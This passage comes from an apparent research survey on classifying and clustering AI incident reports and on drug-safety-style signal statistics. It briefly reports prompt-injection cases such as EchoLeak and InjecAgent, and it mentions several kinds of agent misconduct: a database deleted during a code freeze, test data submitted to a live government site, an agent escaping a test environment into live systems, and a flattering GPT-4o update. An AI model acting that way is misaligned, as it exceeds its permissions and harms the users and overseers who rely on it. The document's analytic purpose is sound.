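AIR's trigger field has already revealed a gap in testing. InjecAgent, a set of tests for AI agents, combines 17 tools with 62 attacks to make 1,054 cases, and in every case an attacker has hidden instructions in the data that a tool returns. But 92 of AIR's 487 records had no adversary, and 87 of those involved real harm. An agent could pass every InjecAgent test and still delete a database during a code freeze. AIR can't show how common such failures are, because its records depend on what people choose to publish.

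### What agreement figures measure

Several projects have measured how well coders of AI incidents agree, and most of the figures look good. They cover quite different tasks.

Jiao, Chen and colleagues coded 1,331 incidents involving children in *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026). They compared two coders' labels on 150 of these incidents, for both the type of harm and the "failure mode", the mechanism most directly involved. Allmendinger and colleagues had two language models label incidents for the DISC corpus by type of harm, who suffered it, where it arose and which companies provided or deployed the system.

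Two other projects coded causes from better information. *Enhancing reliability in AI inference services* (Ranganathan, Zhang and Wu, 2025) uses internal logs and engineers' post-incident reports to sort 156 serious failures of a Microsoft service for running language models into four kinds of root cause. The researchers labelled 31 of the incidents a second time to measure agreement. *Evaluation Blindness* (2026) defines six classes of failure in how people measure AI systems. Its author and an engineer at Meta each sorted 20 incidents into these classes from written descriptions.

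| Source | What the coders labelled | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Wiegmann and Shappell | Causes that investigators had already listed | 0.71 |
| Jiao and colleagues | Type of harm | 0.73 |
| Jiao and colleagues | Failure mode | 0.67 |
| Allmendinger and colleagues | Type of harm | 0.88–0.90 |
| Allmendinger and colleagues | Company that deployed the system | 0.66–0.84 |
| Ranganathan and colleagues | Root cause, from internal records | 0.89 |
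| *Evaluation Blindness* | Class of failure, from descriptions | 1.00 |
| Kumar and colleagues | Who acted, trigger and safeguard | None published |

Jiao and colleagues report Krippendorff's alpha, which is interpreted much like kappa, and the other figures are kappas. Alpha should exceed 0.80 for firm conclusions, so they treat all their findings about failure modes as provisional. Agreement was slightly lower on failure modes than on harm, but with 150 incidents the difference could be due to chance.

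None of DISC's labels describes a cause, so its high figures don't show that coders can agree on causes. Two coders could agree that A destroyed data and D harmed nobody, and still disagree about whether the two agents failed in the same way. The two language models also both came from Anthropic, so they may make some of the same mistakes. However, one of them reached a kappa of 0.92 against a human coder on 100 incidents, which is reassuring about the labels DISC does have.

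The two highest figures for causes depend partly on how the coders decided ambiguous cases. When an incident at Microsoft had several contributing factors, the coders chose whichever came first in the summary. This rule produces agreement whether or not that factor mattered most. In *Evaluation Blindness*, one error by a Waymo self-driving car could have gone into either of two classes, and both coders chose the same one because that cause was in the description. These results suggest that people can code causes consistently when someone has already investigated and written the cause down, much as with HFACS, but they are weak evidence about coding causes from news stories.

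AIR reports no figure for agreement between coders because its second reviewer could see the first coder's labels and may have accepted plausible ones they wouldn't have chosen. This caution makes AIR look worse than projects that report a figure, but it isn't evidence that AIR's labels are worse.

### Language models as coders

Public collections receive more reports than their editors can code by hand. *Scalable AI Incident Classification* (Mylius, 2025) describes a tool that used a Claude model to label every incident in the AIID under the MIT taxonomies, with a short reason for each decision. The tool also rates the severity of the harm. In spot checks, its rating differed from a human's by one or two points for about 20% of incidents.

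MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) tested eight language models on ten AIID incidents. Two experts coded the incidents separately, then discussed their disagreements to settle on final labels. On the causal taxonomy, every model agreed with the final labels more often than the experts had agreed with each other. The experts agreed poorly on severity, with a weighted kappa of 0.31.

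The comparison favours the models. Suppose two experts agree on 70% of labels and, when they disagree, each expert's choice becomes the final label half the time. Each expert then matches the final labels 85% of the time. A model that matches them 75% of the time exceeds the experts' 70% agreement with each other, but is less accurate than either expert. The pilot also used only ten incidents, and the causal taxonomy covers only who caused the harm, whether they meant to, and when. The pilot is reasonable evidence that language models can fill in those three fields, but it did not test whether they can distinguish a misunderstanding from a bad decision.

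Lambros and Wilson (2026), in *Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)*, ran a larger test that did ask models about mechanisms. Three language models sorted 6,639 incidents, mostly technical security notices, into 20 kinds of risk. A person labelled 1,200 of the incidents before seeing the models' choices. Checked against those labels, the models' precision was 93% for prompt injection, but only 31% for leaks of an AI system's hidden instructions and 13% for attacks on stores of embeddings. The models struggled to separate leaks of hidden instructions from prompt injection, partly because attackers often extract the instructions to write a better injection.

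Errors like these affect links more than single labels, because a link is reliable only if both incidents are labelled correctly. If the errors are independent, both labels are correct in about 86% of pairs labelled as prompt injection, but in fewer than 2% of pairs labelled as attacks on embeddings. Lambros and Wilson checked precision only on the technical notices, so the models' precision on the 342 news-style reports in the same collection is unknown.

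### When the reports don't contain the cause

Public reports seldom give the causes of an incident, which is the most basic objection to coding them. In June 2025 researchers showed that an email with hidden instructions could make Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant for office work, leak confidential data. They published their method and Microsoft fixed the flaw, so the public record is unusually good. But when Ezell and colleagues coded the case, called EchoLeak, they couldn't tell whether the model had mistaken the hidden text for the user's request or had recognised an attack and obeyed it anyway. Training a model to spot such instructions would help only with the first failure. Finding out which one occurred would take logs and reasoning traces that only Microsoft has.

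For 390 of AIR's 487 records, the sources don't show whether a safeguard held or failed. Kumar and colleagues mark these as unknown and leave safeguard outcomes out of their statistics. This is the right way to handle gaps, as long as searches treat an unknown as neither a match nor a mismatch. Two unknowns should not count as a match for the same reason that two blank fields should not make reports look like duplicates. If an unknown counted as a mismatch, a report with few details could never be linked to another.

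Marking labels as unknown or potential keeps readers from mistaking guesses for findings, but it doesn't supply the missing information. If most of the important fields are unknown, a search by cause will miss most of the true links, however good the codebook is.

### Coders find what their scheme names

A codebook also limits what coders can find. *The Quiet Path from Seemingly Minor Design Errors to Workplace AI Incidents* (De Miguel Velázquez, Šćepanović and colleagues, 2026) attributes 83.6% of 214 workplace incidents to AI systems whose traits did not suit the workers who used them. Its codebook has twelve pairs of opposite traits, such as imaginative and practical. A language model judged whether each system had shown a trait that workers in that job did not want, and whether the incident would still have occurred if the system had shown the opposite trait.

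That question resembles the fix test but doesn't require the fix to be a specific change somebody could make. The most common mismatch was an AI that was "basic" when workers wanted it to be "precise". Almost any error would have been less likely if the system had been more precise, so the label fits a large share of failures without identifying a fix. When a chatbot invents court cases for a lawyer, "too imaginative" fairly describes the output but doesn't explain why the model made them up. A codebook about training data, or about lawyers who don't check their sources, could probably account for many of the same incidents.

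Two researchers checked the model's labels on 100 incidents. Their kappa with each other was 0.87, and the model's kappa against their joint verdict was 0.90. This high agreement doesn't show that traits were the best explanation for the incidents, because the researchers judged only whether the listed traits applied. Like AIR's second reviewer, they could see the existing labels while judging. De Miguel Velázquez and colleagues acknowledge that factors outside their codebook may also have contributed.

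Investigators can also miss causes they don't look for. Wiegmann and Shappell found a supervisory or organisational cause in only 16% of the airline accidents they coded. They suggest that such causes may matter less in commercial aviation than Reason's model predicts, or that they may contribute to most accidents but investigators rarely identify them. Coding alone can't show which explanation is right, because coders only see what the investigators wrote down.

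Coding incidents under several unrelated schemes helps, since a link that appears under two of them is less likely to come from the wording of one. An "other" label also helps if coders feel free to use it. In AIR, 113 records have a trigger in the "other" family, and those records are a good place to look for kinds of failure that the codebook lacks. Goals, Methods and Failures lets coders create new labels, which makes it less rigid but allows one cause to end up under two names. Grouping records without any fixed codebook is even less rigid.

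### Is there a root cause to code?

A deeper objection, which follows from the work of some safety theorists, is that an incident has no "root cause" to record in a database. The engineer Nancy Leveson treats an accident as a failure to keep a whole system within safe limits, rather than as the end of a chain that began with one fault. The psychologist Erik Hollnagel argues that investigators construct causes after the event more than they discover them.

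Shappell and Wiegmann, who created HFACS, largely agree. They write that accidents have no single cause and that even choosing a "primary" one is full of problems, which is why HFACS has four levels. The objection is strongest against schemes that allow only one label. In 2025 an AI weapons detector at a high school near Baltimore mistook a student's bag of chips for a gun, and armed police handcuffed the student. Jiao and colleagues code this as a general failure of reliability. They also note that nobody had to confirm the alarm before armed police responded, but their counts leave this out because their scheme records only the most direct failure. The missing human check is probably easier to fix than the detector's reliability, and recording it as a second cause would link the case to the database deletions, where a person's approval would also have prevented much of the harm.

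The fix test only requires two incidents to share one factor that somebody could change, so coders don't need to identify a root cause. They can record every factor that the evidence supports, however indirectly it contributed to the harm.

When each incident has several labels, more pairs match by chance. If a codebook had 20 equally common causes and every incident had four of them, 62% of random pairs would share at least one. As in the search for duplicates, a match on a rare label should count for much more than a match on a common one. A search can also require matches on two or more labels, although this would exclude some true links.

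Some failures still fit poorly. In April 2025 an update made OpenAI's GPT-4o model excessively flattering. Ezell and colleagues recount that OpenAI had made several changes that each looked beneficial, and suspected that the combination had caused the problem. A coder could list every change, but each label alone would be misleading, and another developer might get the same result from a different combination. Under Leveson's approach, the coder would look instead at the controls, such as the pre-release checks that failed to stop the update. "Release checks missed a change in behaviour" is a factor that coders can record, and it could link releases with no technical fault in common. This answers part of the objection, but a list of factors still can't show how they interacted, so the coder also needs to describe that in words.

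Hollnagel's point is a good reason to treat codes as judgments that may change. For example, a coder who relied on Anthropic's July 2026 account of its incidents would have had to revise the labels in September. AIR makes revision easier by giving each record a permanent identifier that doesn't depend on its labels, and by separating labels that a rule added from those a person chose. A full entry would record each label's date, coder, supporting passage and codebook version. The version matters because codebooks have to change. Sidhu and colleagues point out that a scheme based on the technology of ten years ago would now put most incidents under "other".

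## Grouping failures by an extracted cause

A codebook has no label for a kind of failure its authors never thought of. Another approach is to have a language model state the cause of each failure in its own words, and then to group the statements that describe the same cause. The groups serve as the categories, so a new kind of failure can form its own group.

In *Mining Root Cause Knowledge from Cloud Service Incident Investigations for AIOps*, Saha and Hoi (2022) tried an early version at Salesforce, a business software company. They used about 2,000 reviews that engineers wrote after cloud services failed. Small language models picked out the phrase in each review that best answered a question about the root cause. When experts checked a sample of 320 root-cause texts, 79% of the phrases were exactly right. The software then clustered the phrases and labelled each cluster with its most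 characteristic words. One of the largest clusters was labelled "a bug in, packet loss latency, db psu", so either the cluster mixed several causes or the labelling was poor.

Saha and Hoi also found that comparing whole reviews was of little use, because most reviews followed the same template and so looked alike. On a 100-point scale of shared phrasing, reviews picked at random scored 41 against a target review, and the top results of their best search averaged only 55.

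### What counts as the cause

Projects that use models to explain failed agent runs have different rules for choosing the cause. *AgentRx* (2026) chooses the earliest error that the agent doesn't recover from. *ACCORD* (2026) allows several labels per run, and the main one is the cause you would fix if you could fix only one. For the deletion on Replit, AgentRx's rule would select the moment the agent acted against the code freeze, while ACCORD's rule might select the agent's access to live data. Statements written under different rules shouldn't be pooled for grouping, because two accounts of the same failure could end up in different groups.

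*Agents' Last Exam* (2026) required the model to cite a file and field in the run's records for every claim, and to separate confirmed errors from causes it had only inferred. An analyst could then group failures by confirmed errors first and treat the inferred causes as tentative.

### How ProbeAgent forms groups

*ProbeAgent* (Huang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) describes the most complete method of this kind. The team tested 22 combinations of a language model and a harness, the software that connects the model to its tools and decides when a run ends. Their system started from 14 tasks in 10 public benchmarks, built 347 test environments and collected 1,244 failures.

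For each failure, a model (GPT-5.6) reads the task, the test result and the full record of what the agent did. It writes a summary and fills in four fields. The table shows what it might write for two incidents in the running example.

| Field | A: deletion on Replit | D: visa applications |
|---|---|---|
| Cause (wrong or missing action) | Deleted a live database | Submitted test data to a live government site |
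| Corrective action | Stop and ask before making changes | Stop and report that the practice form is broken |
| Trigger | Code freeze in force | Practice form fails to load |
| Task stage | Unknown | Opening the form |

The software joins the summary and the fields into one text and turns it into an embedding e. All these texts describe an agent failing at a task, so their embeddings have a lot in common. To remove the shared part, the software subtracts the average embedding ē of the whole collection and rescales the result to length 1:

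v = (e − ē) / |e − ē|

The similarity of two failures is then v₁ · v₂. If two failures had the embeddings (10, 1) and (10, −1), and the average was (10, 0), their cosine similarity would be 0.98 before the subtraction. Afterwards they would be (0, 1) and (0, −1), with a similarity of −1. The effect on real embeddings is smaller. Huang and colleagues measured it on 12 failures that they had sorted by hand into three kinds. The subtraction lowered the average similarity from 0.704 to 0.027 within a kind and from 0.656 to −0.135 between kinds, so the gap between them more than tripled.

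The next step decides how similar two failures must be to count as the same. A model judges a sample of pairs from across the whole range of similarity, comparing their explanations, triggers and corrections, and labels each pair as the same mechanism or different ones. The software uses these labels to set two thresholds:

t₊ = the lowest t for which P(same | similarity ≥ t) ≥ 0.90

t₋ = the highest t for which P(different | similarity ≤ t) ≥ 0.98

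It links every pair at or above t₊ and no pair at or below t₋. It sends a pair between these thresholds to the judge only if one failure is among the other's 15 nearest neighbours.

Links alone would let a chain of similar pairs join unrelated failures, as happened with news reports in RiskNet. ProbeAgent therefore applies a density rule to each group K:

d_in(K) − d_out(K) ≥ μ

d_in is the average similarity over all pairs inside the group, and d_out is the highest similarity between any member and any failure outside it. Huang and colleagues set μ to 0.02 for their main results. If three failures have pairwise similarities of 0.70, 0.65 and 0.60, d_in is 0.65. If the most similar failure outside the group has a similarity of 0.64 to one of them, the difference is 0.01, which is below μ, so the group fails the test. The software then removes the group's weakest links until the group splits,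 and tests each part again.

Finally, a model writes a description of each group, and the judge checks that it fits every member and none of the 15 most similar failures outside the group. For example, in one group of eight failures, agents handed a customer over to a human and then left out the required closing steps. Of the 565 groups, 536 got a description that passed.

### What ProbeAgent's results show

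In a test on 961 failures with μ at 0.05, removing the density rule reduced the number of groups from 505 to 23, one of which contained 650 failures.

Huang and colleagues also set aside a quarter of the failures and had a model assign them to groups using only the groups' descriptions. The judge then compared each assigned failure with the first member of its group and agreed with 88.5% of the assignments, not counting failures that matched no description. The same model judged pairs while the groups were forming, made the assignments and judged them, so the figure mostly measures how consistent the model is. In the test on 961 failures, agreement was 91.8% when the groups were formed with more than 7,000 calls to the judge, and 92.1% when a single threshold replaced the judge.

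In a better check, two human annotators each saw 30 failures, once with the assigned description and once with the description of a similar group. On average, they accepted 90% of the assigned descriptions and rejected 83% of the others. This is good evidence that the descriptions are accurate, but it doesn't show whether ProbeAgent finds all the failures that belong together.

ProbeAgent seems to split failures into too many groups. Of its 565 groups, 361 contain a single failure. It spread the 264 failures that a standard eight-category scheme labeled "incomplete" over 163 groups. Some of this splitting is useful, since an agent that plans without acting needs a different fix from one that stops before saving its file. But one description covers agents that kept researching and never created the required file "when the deliverable is a JSON file". This would exclude an agent that did the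 same with a spreadsheet, although the same fix would probably help both. The density rule may contribute to the splitting because it compares an average inside the group with a maximum outside it, so one similar failure outside a large group can break the group up.

Only 27 groups contain failures from more than one combination of model and harness. This low number matters because links between different systems are the most important ones for an incident database. It may partly reflect real differences between the agents.

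ProbeAgent also tests some of its explanations by building new tasks that keep the suspected trigger but change the setting, then running the same agent on them. Of the 119 explanations tested, 48 described an error that never recurred, and only 20 described one that recurred in at least two-thirds of three or more new tasks. An error that doesn't recur may have been a fluke or specific to the original task, or the explanation may have been wrong.

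### Broader groups

*Using Grounded Theory for Agent Behavior Analysis at Scale* (Lu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) presents AutoTraceGT, which produces a codebook of one or two dozen categories instead of hundreds of groups. Grounded theory is a social science method in which researchers label what they see in their material, group the labels, and revise the groups as they read more.

AutoTraceGT does this with language models. The first gives each episode in an agent's record a label of two to five words, with a quotation as evidence. A second groups the labels from a batch of 30 records into categories, and a third compares these with the existing codebook, merging them where possible and adding the rest as new categories. The process stops once new categories make up less than a fifth of the changes for two consecutive rounds. Building a complete codebook with a small model cost between $0.74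 and $1.91.

Lu and colleagues compared the codebooks with lists of failure types that experts had drawn up from the same records. A model classified whether pairs of descriptions referred to the same failure, based partly on whether a fix for one would also address the other. On three benchmarks, the codebooks covered 75%, 74% and 91% of the experts' failure types. Two graduate students also labelled 100 of the pairs. Their kappa agreement was 0.74 with each other, and 0.66 and 0.76 with the model.

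A language model can therefore judge about as consistently as people whether two descriptions refer to one failure. But the pairs were definitions of general failure types, and nobody built the fixes to test them. AutoTraceGT also uses the question about fixes only to score its codebook, not to form its categories. It instructs the first model to name behaviour without diagnosing why it happened.

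Its categories can therefore include failures with different causes. One category, "edit application errors", grew from 9 supporting examples to 84 as the software merged ten similar proposals into it. The category includes edits to the wrong file, broken indentation and duplicated code. Checking the file name before each edit would prevent edits to the wrong file, but not the other two mistakes.

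A simpler method is to have a model group a batch of explanations all at once. The prompt in *Demystifying Agent Skills* (2026) sets a target of 8 to 14 named groups per batch and requires every record to go into exactly one. A failure unlike any other is therefore likely to end up in a group where it doesn't belong.

In *Results and Retrospective Analysis of the CODS 2025 ASSETOPSBENCH Challenge*, Patel, Shyalika and colleagues (2026) grouped failures using only their very short titles. AssetOpsBench tests agents on maintaining industrial equipment. The competition had produced 36,884 descriptions of failures under 999 different titles, and the researchers clustered the titles' embeddings. Each title started as its own cluster, and the software kept merging the two closest clusters until the average cosine distance between them (1 minus the cosine similarity) exceeded 0.35.

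The two largest clusters, "Lack of Final Answer" and "Inadequate Error Handling", together contained a fifth of all the failures. An agent can fail to give a final answer because it ran out of time, lost track of the task or had no access to the data, and each cause needs a different fix. The titles averaged 26 characters, which left little room to state a cause. Patel and colleagues acknowledge that the titles leave out context and that the result depends on the threshold and the embedding model.

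### Filtering text matches by shared factors

*Diviner*, the tool Meta uses to investigate faults in its computer systems, searches for similar past incidents instead of sorting them into fixed groups. It stores separate embeddings of each past incident's context, symptoms, cause and remedy. An engineer who knows only the symptoms of a new incident can therefore search for similar symptoms without a long description of the remedy affecting the results. The tool then filters or reorders the matches by recorded factors, such as the affected service, the type of failure and the responsible team.

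The engineer can also see from these factors why a past incident came up, which a similarity score can't show. The causes in the index come from incidents that engineers have already reviewed, so they are more reliable than explanations a model infers by itself. Even so, the system identified the exact cause in only 45% of the investigations that Meta scored.

The choice of factors determines which incidents the filter can find. Filtering by product or company would remove D from a search that started from A, while filtering by what the agent was allowed to do, or by whether it had encountered a block, might keep it.

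Separate embeddings could help with A and D too. ProbeAgent combines all its fields into one text, and most of the words in the columns for A and D would concern databases and government forms. Their corrective actions are much more similar, since both begin with stopping. An index of corrective actions alone might rank the two incidents as similar, though it would also return many failures where "stop and ask" is merely sensible advice.

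### Scoring a grouping

The most direct way to score a grouping is to compare it with links made by experts. Every pair inside a group counts as a proposed link, and precision and recall measure these against the experts' links.

The table shows scores for four ways of grouping the reports from the example. B is a duplicate of A, so they count as one incident, leaving four incidents and six possible pairs. The experts' links depend on the fix they have in mind. If the fix is to train agents to stop when they are blocked, the links are A–C, A–D and C–D, assuming that the hypothesis about D is right and that C's agent was blocked. If the fix is to require a person's approval for deletions, the links are A–C, A–E and C–E.

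| Grouping | Links proposed | Precision and recall: stop at a block | Precision and recall: approve deletions |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, C, E together; D alone | 3 | 33%, 33% | 100%, 100% |
| A, C, D together; E alone | 3 | 100%, 100% | 33%, 33% |
| A, C together; D and E alone | 1 | 100%, 33% | 100%, 33% |
| All together | 6 | 50%, 100% | 50%, 100% |

The same grouping can score perfectly for one fix and poorly for another, so a score means little unless the experts have agreed on the kind of fix. Duplicates also distort the score. If B counted as a separate incident, the first grouping would get credit for linking A to B and would score 50% on both measures for the fix of stopping at a block.

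Large groups also dominate a pairwise score. The group of 650 failures that formed without ProbeAgent's density rule contains 210,925 pairs, nearly half of the possible pairs among the 961 failures. One bad merge of that size would outweigh everything the method got right. None of the four systems has a published pairwise score against expert links.

Stability is easier to measure because it needs no experts. An analyst reruns the method with a different sample, model or order of records and checks which pairs stay together. Lu and colleagues compared whole codebooks instead. Repeat runs with the same set-up had an average similarity of 0.923, but even codebooks from different benchmarks or models had a median similarity of 0.791. The researchers calculated similarity from each codebook's average embedding, which gives little evidence of whether the same failures stayed together.

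Adding records can change a grouping too. As ProbeAgent's collection grew from 664 to 1,244 failures, the threshold for automatically linking a pair fell from 0.630 to 0.568, and the average embedding presumably shifted. Two old failures could become linked without anyone learning anything new about them. *Diviner* avoids a similar problem by keeping each investigation on one dated copy of its index. A stable grouping can still be wrong, though, because a model with a consistent bias will make the same wrong groups every time.

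The third test is the most relevant to a shared cause. An analyst takes a fix derived from one member of a group and tries it on the other members and on some similar failures outside the group. If it works on the members but not on the others, the group is probably right for that fix. ProbeAgent records a corrective action for every failure. These could be a starting point, but its tests check whether an error recurs, not whether the correction prevents it. The wording of the fix would also matter, since "report a broken practice form" is too narrow to have helped on Replit and "be more careful" is too vague to test.

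### When the stated cause is wrong

All these methods depend on the stated cause. *Root-Cause Attribution Is a Search Problem* (Raj, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 50 failed agent runs in which people had labelled the first error that mattered. The median record was 286,000 tokens long. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 0.471 out of 1 on F1, which combines precision and recall. It tended to settle on a plausible cause before reading all the relevant evidence. When further prompts told it to challenge its answer and look at evidence it hadn't read, its score rose to 0.608. GPT-5.5 improved from 0.356 to 0.569 with the same prompts, but did equally well when only told to reconsider.

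Human investigators need several passes too. Raj and colleagues describe how an agent running on OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment and into the live systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Investigators went through more than 70,000 messages and files, and on each new pass they found evidence they had missed before.

Wrong causes hide real links between failures, just as wrong labels do. They can also create false links, because a model that overuses one plausible explanation will apply it to many unrelated failures. Those failures then form a group with a clear description, and nothing in the text reveals the mistake.

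The stated cause can also be the agent's own excuse, since AutoTraceGT draws on the reasoning that agents write as they work. Anthropic's models kept describing the internet as a simulation, and the company later withdrew its strong claims about what they had believed. A model extracting causes from those records might well give "mistook a real system for a simulated one" each time. The resulting group would show that the agents had written similar things, which is a weaker finding than a shared cause. To reduce this risk, the extracting model could first explain each failure from the actions alone, and an analyst could then check whether adding the agent's reasoning changes the explanation.

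Also, ProbeAgent's fields can only record something the agent did wrong. When Huang and colleagues checked 20 of their test environments by hand, six had a wrong expected answer or an ambiguous output format, so faulty tests may have caused some of the "failures". Lax permissions would be equally hard to record as a cause. The fields would therefore suit the theory linking A to D through the agents' behaviour much better than the one linking A to E through what the tools could do.

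These systems also had much better evidence than a public incident database usually has. ProbeAgent and AutoTraceGT worked from full records of benchmark runs, and Saha and Hoi's models only had to find a cause that an engineer had already written down. A news story may contain neither a full record nor a stated cause. Repeated questioning wouldn't help much, because Raj and colleagues found that on short records, where the model had already seen most of the evidence, extra rounds often pushed it towards a wrong answer.

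Report C may be so thin that a model that doesn't invent details would leave the trigger, the stage and probably the corrective action blank. ProbeAgent drops blank fields before it computes the embedding, so only the surface description would remain. The comparison would then differ little from an ordinary text search.

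## Detecting that a group of linked incidents is growing

Suppose a collection contains a group of incidents that have the same cause and involve the same AI model. The collection's maintainers need to know whether the group is large enough, or growing fast enough, to justify an investigation. They could judge this from a failure rate, but outsiders rarely know how many tasks a model has performed. Drug regulators have a similar problem, because they seldom know exactly how many people have taken a drug. Since the late 1990s, they have routinely used statistics that can be calculated from the reports alone.

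### Comparing shares instead of rates

The statistics test whether an adverse event makes up a larger share of the reports about one drug than of the reports about all other drugs. The same comparison works for AI models and causes. In a made-up example with 10,000 reports, 400 concern model M, 50 have cause C (unrelated to report C), and 12 have both. Cause C might be an agent continuing despite a block, which is the suspected link between the Replit deletion and the visa applications.

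| | Cause C | Other causes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model M | 12 | 388 | 400 |
| Other models | 38 | 9,562 | 9,600 |
| Total | 50 | 9,950 | 10,000 |

The proportional reporting ratio (PRR) divides one share by the other:

PRR = (12/400) / (38/9,600) = 3.0% / 0.40% = 7.6

Evans, Waller and Davis (2001), in *Use of proportional reporting ratios (PRRs) for signal generation*, developed the measure using the UK's Yellow Card reports on suspected side effects. It works without a count of users because the number of reports in any cell is roughly

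uses of the model × failures per use × chance that someone reports a failure

If people use M twice as much, the 12 and the 388 should both double, and M's share stays at 3%. The share doesn't depend on the number of uses, but it still depends on the failure rate and the chance of a report.

The information component (IC) compares the number of reports that link a model to a cause with the number expected if the two were unrelated. Cause C appears in 50 of 10,000 reports, so the expected number among 400 reports about model M is 400 × 50 / 10,000 = 2.

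IC = log₂((observed + 0.5) / (expected + 0.5)) = log₂(12.5 / 2.5) = 2.3

An IC of 0 means that the collection has as many reports as expected, and each additional point means twice as many. The added halves keep tiny numbers from producing huge ratios. For example, one report against an expected 0.01 is a ratio of 100, but only 2.9 with the halves. This adjustment follows *Shrinkage observed-to-expected ratios for robust and transparent large-scale pattern discovery* (Norén, Hopstadius and Bate, 2011).

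Twelve reports could still be a coincidence, so analysts look at the lower end of a 95% interval around the IC. *A systemic pharmacovigilance assessment of ophthalmic atropine*, a study of an eye medicine, gives the usual approximation:

lower bound = IC − 3.3 / (observed + 0.5)^0.5 − 2 / (observed + 0.5)^1.5

For M and C, the lower bound is 2.3 − 0.93 − 0.05, or about 1.3. A lower bound above zero counts as a signal, meaning that the combination is reported more often than expected and is worth investigating. With only one or two reports, the lower bound is always negative, however small the expected number, so a signal requires at least three reports.

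### Recounting the same 12 reports

The signal depends on how the collection sorts and counts its reports.

| How analysts count the 12 reports | Observed | Expected | IC | Lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under cause C | 12 | 2 | 2.3 | 1.3 |
| In each of four surface categories | 13 | 10 | 0.4 | −0.6 |
| In the four surface categories combined | 52 | 40 | 0.4 | −0.1 |
| Under cause C, for each of four versions of M | 3 | 0.5 | 1.8 | −0.3 |
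| As one event | 1 | 1.5 | −0.4 | −4.2 |

The second row shows a collection that sorts by harm. It might put three of the reports under lost data, three under government services, and the rest under two other headings. If each heading has 250 reports, M would usually account for 10 of them. The three reports with cause C raise that to 13, an increase that could easily be due to chance, so the signal disappears even though every report is still in the collection.

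Combining the four categories doesn't restore the signal that the group is growing, because the 12 reports linked to cause C are then mixed with 988 unrelated ones. A broader category helps only if most of the reports it adds are relevant.

Splitting M into versions also removes the signal. If each of four versions has 100 of M's reports and three of the 12, no version has enough to stand out. Analysts therefore have to run the test on each version, in case an update introduced a fault, and on the whole model family, in case all versions share one.

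The last row shows why duplicates have to be removed first. It assumes that the 12 reports are news stories about a single event, so M has one incident with cause C against an expected 1.5. If the rest of the collection has no duplicates, the signal remains only if the 12 stories describe at least six separate incidents. Duplicates can also hide a signal, since repeated stories about other models raise the expected number for M. Barrett and colleagues, who built the duplicate detector vigiMatch, warn of both errors.

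### How medicine chooses between narrow and broad terms

Drug-safety databases use a standard vocabulary, the Medical Dictionary for Regulatory Activities (MedDRA). Reporters describe symptoms in their own words, and coders match each description to a preferred term. *The Development and Use of Office of New Drugs Custom Medical Queries* gives the example of "L hip pain" and "painful right hip", which both become "Pain in hip". Version 24.1 of MedDRA had 25,077 preferred terms in 27 organ classes, according to *Assessment of safety profile of secukinumab in real-world scenario*. The table shows the top four of MedDRA's five levels, with an example from *Ontological and Non-Ontological Resources for Associating Medical Dictionary for Regulatory Activities Terms* and an invented equivalent for AI.

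| MedDRA level | Medical example | Possible AI equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| System organ class | Hepatobiliary disorders | Failures of AI agents |
| High-level group term | Hepatic and hepatobiliary disorders | Actions nobody authorised |
| High-level term | Hepatic viral infections | Carrying on past a block |
| Preferred term | Hepatitis B | Working around a broken tool |

AI incident collections have no shared vocabulary like this. Sidhu and colleagues argue that analysing incidents as a population requires one, along with a common reporting system.

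Narrow terms record more detail, but fewer reports fall under each one. *Challenges in Coding Adverse Events in Clinical Trials*, a systematic review, concludes that MedDRA made coding more specific and signal detection much more difficult. It also found important differences between coders.

The European Medicines Agency's *Guideline on good pharmacovigilance practices (GVP) Module IX Addendum I* (2017) recommends routine screening at the level of preferred terms, which has worked well in tests. It allows analysts to combine terms that are effectively synonyms, meaning that someone reporting a single patient's case without a specialist's help might not know which to choose. The same rule would suit AI reports. Coders often can't tell from a news story whether an agent misunderstood its situation or made a bad decision, so screening could treat the two labels as one and investigators could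 separate them later.

MedDRA's tree also keeps some related terms apart. Anaphylactic shock can affect the kidneys, liver, heart and lungs, so its signs fall under several organ classes. Standardised MedDRA queries gather related terms from across the tree. Version 24.1 had 109 of these queries. *MedDRA Labeling Groupings to Improve Safety Communication in Product Labels* explains that one query can cover the signs, symptoms, diagnoses and tests that relate to a condition.

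A standing query for "carried on past a block" could do the same for AI incidents. Whatever the harm, it would gather every record with that cause label, plus records that mention a code freeze, an ignored instruction or a form that failed to load. It should return both the Replit deletion and the visa applications. Searching for those details would also bring in irrelevant records, so someone would have to check the results.

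Analysts need to define which incidents count as similar before they run the statistics. If someone notices 12 similar incidents involving M, writes a definition to fit them and then tests whether M has unusually many, the answer will nearly always be yes. A fairer test would apply the definition to all 10,000 reports with equal care, or only to reports that arrive afterwards.

The evidence on whether grouping helps is mixed. *How to interact with medical terminologies?* describes tests in which grouped terms produced more signals, but not necessarily earlier ones. Its explanation is that the groups were probably too large. *An algorithm to detect unexpected increases in frequency of reports* describes a compromise used in EudraVigilance, the EU's drug-safety database. The researchers defined each safety concern broadly but ran the calculation for each preferred term. A contaminated drug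 that causes blood clots might produce reports of portal vein thrombosis or of thrombophlebitis, and a rise in either could reveal the problem. This works only if at least one narrow term collects enough reports, which none of the four surface categories did.

*Semantic Similarity‐Informed Bayesian Borrowing for Quantitative Signal Detection of Adverse Events* (Haguinet, Painter and colleagues, 2026) keeps the terms separate but uses evidence about each term to inform estimates for similar ones. MedDRA places "eyelid oedema" far from "periorbital oedema", although both mean swelling around the eye. The method gives every pair of terms a similarity score between 0 and 1. To estimate a drug's IC for one term, it starts from the drug's ICs for similar terms, giving more weight to closer terms and more certain estimates. It then updates this estimate with the term's own reports. If those reports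 conflict with the evidence from similar terms, the method gives that evidence less weight.

Researchers at the Uppsala Monitoring Centre have instead clustered whole reports by the combinations of adverse events they list. In 2017 they applied this to reports about HPV vaccines and found groups that combined symptoms such as headache, dizziness and fatigue. The symptoms overlapped with those of syndromes that regulators were then investigating, but the reports often named no diagnosis, so a search by diagnosis would have missed those reports. AI reports often describe behaviour without naming a cause, so the approach might suit them too. However, the groups depend on what people happen to report together in one database. Haguinet and colleagues based their similarity scores on medical vocabularies alone to avoid this weakness.

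### How early and how accurately the statistics flag drug reactions

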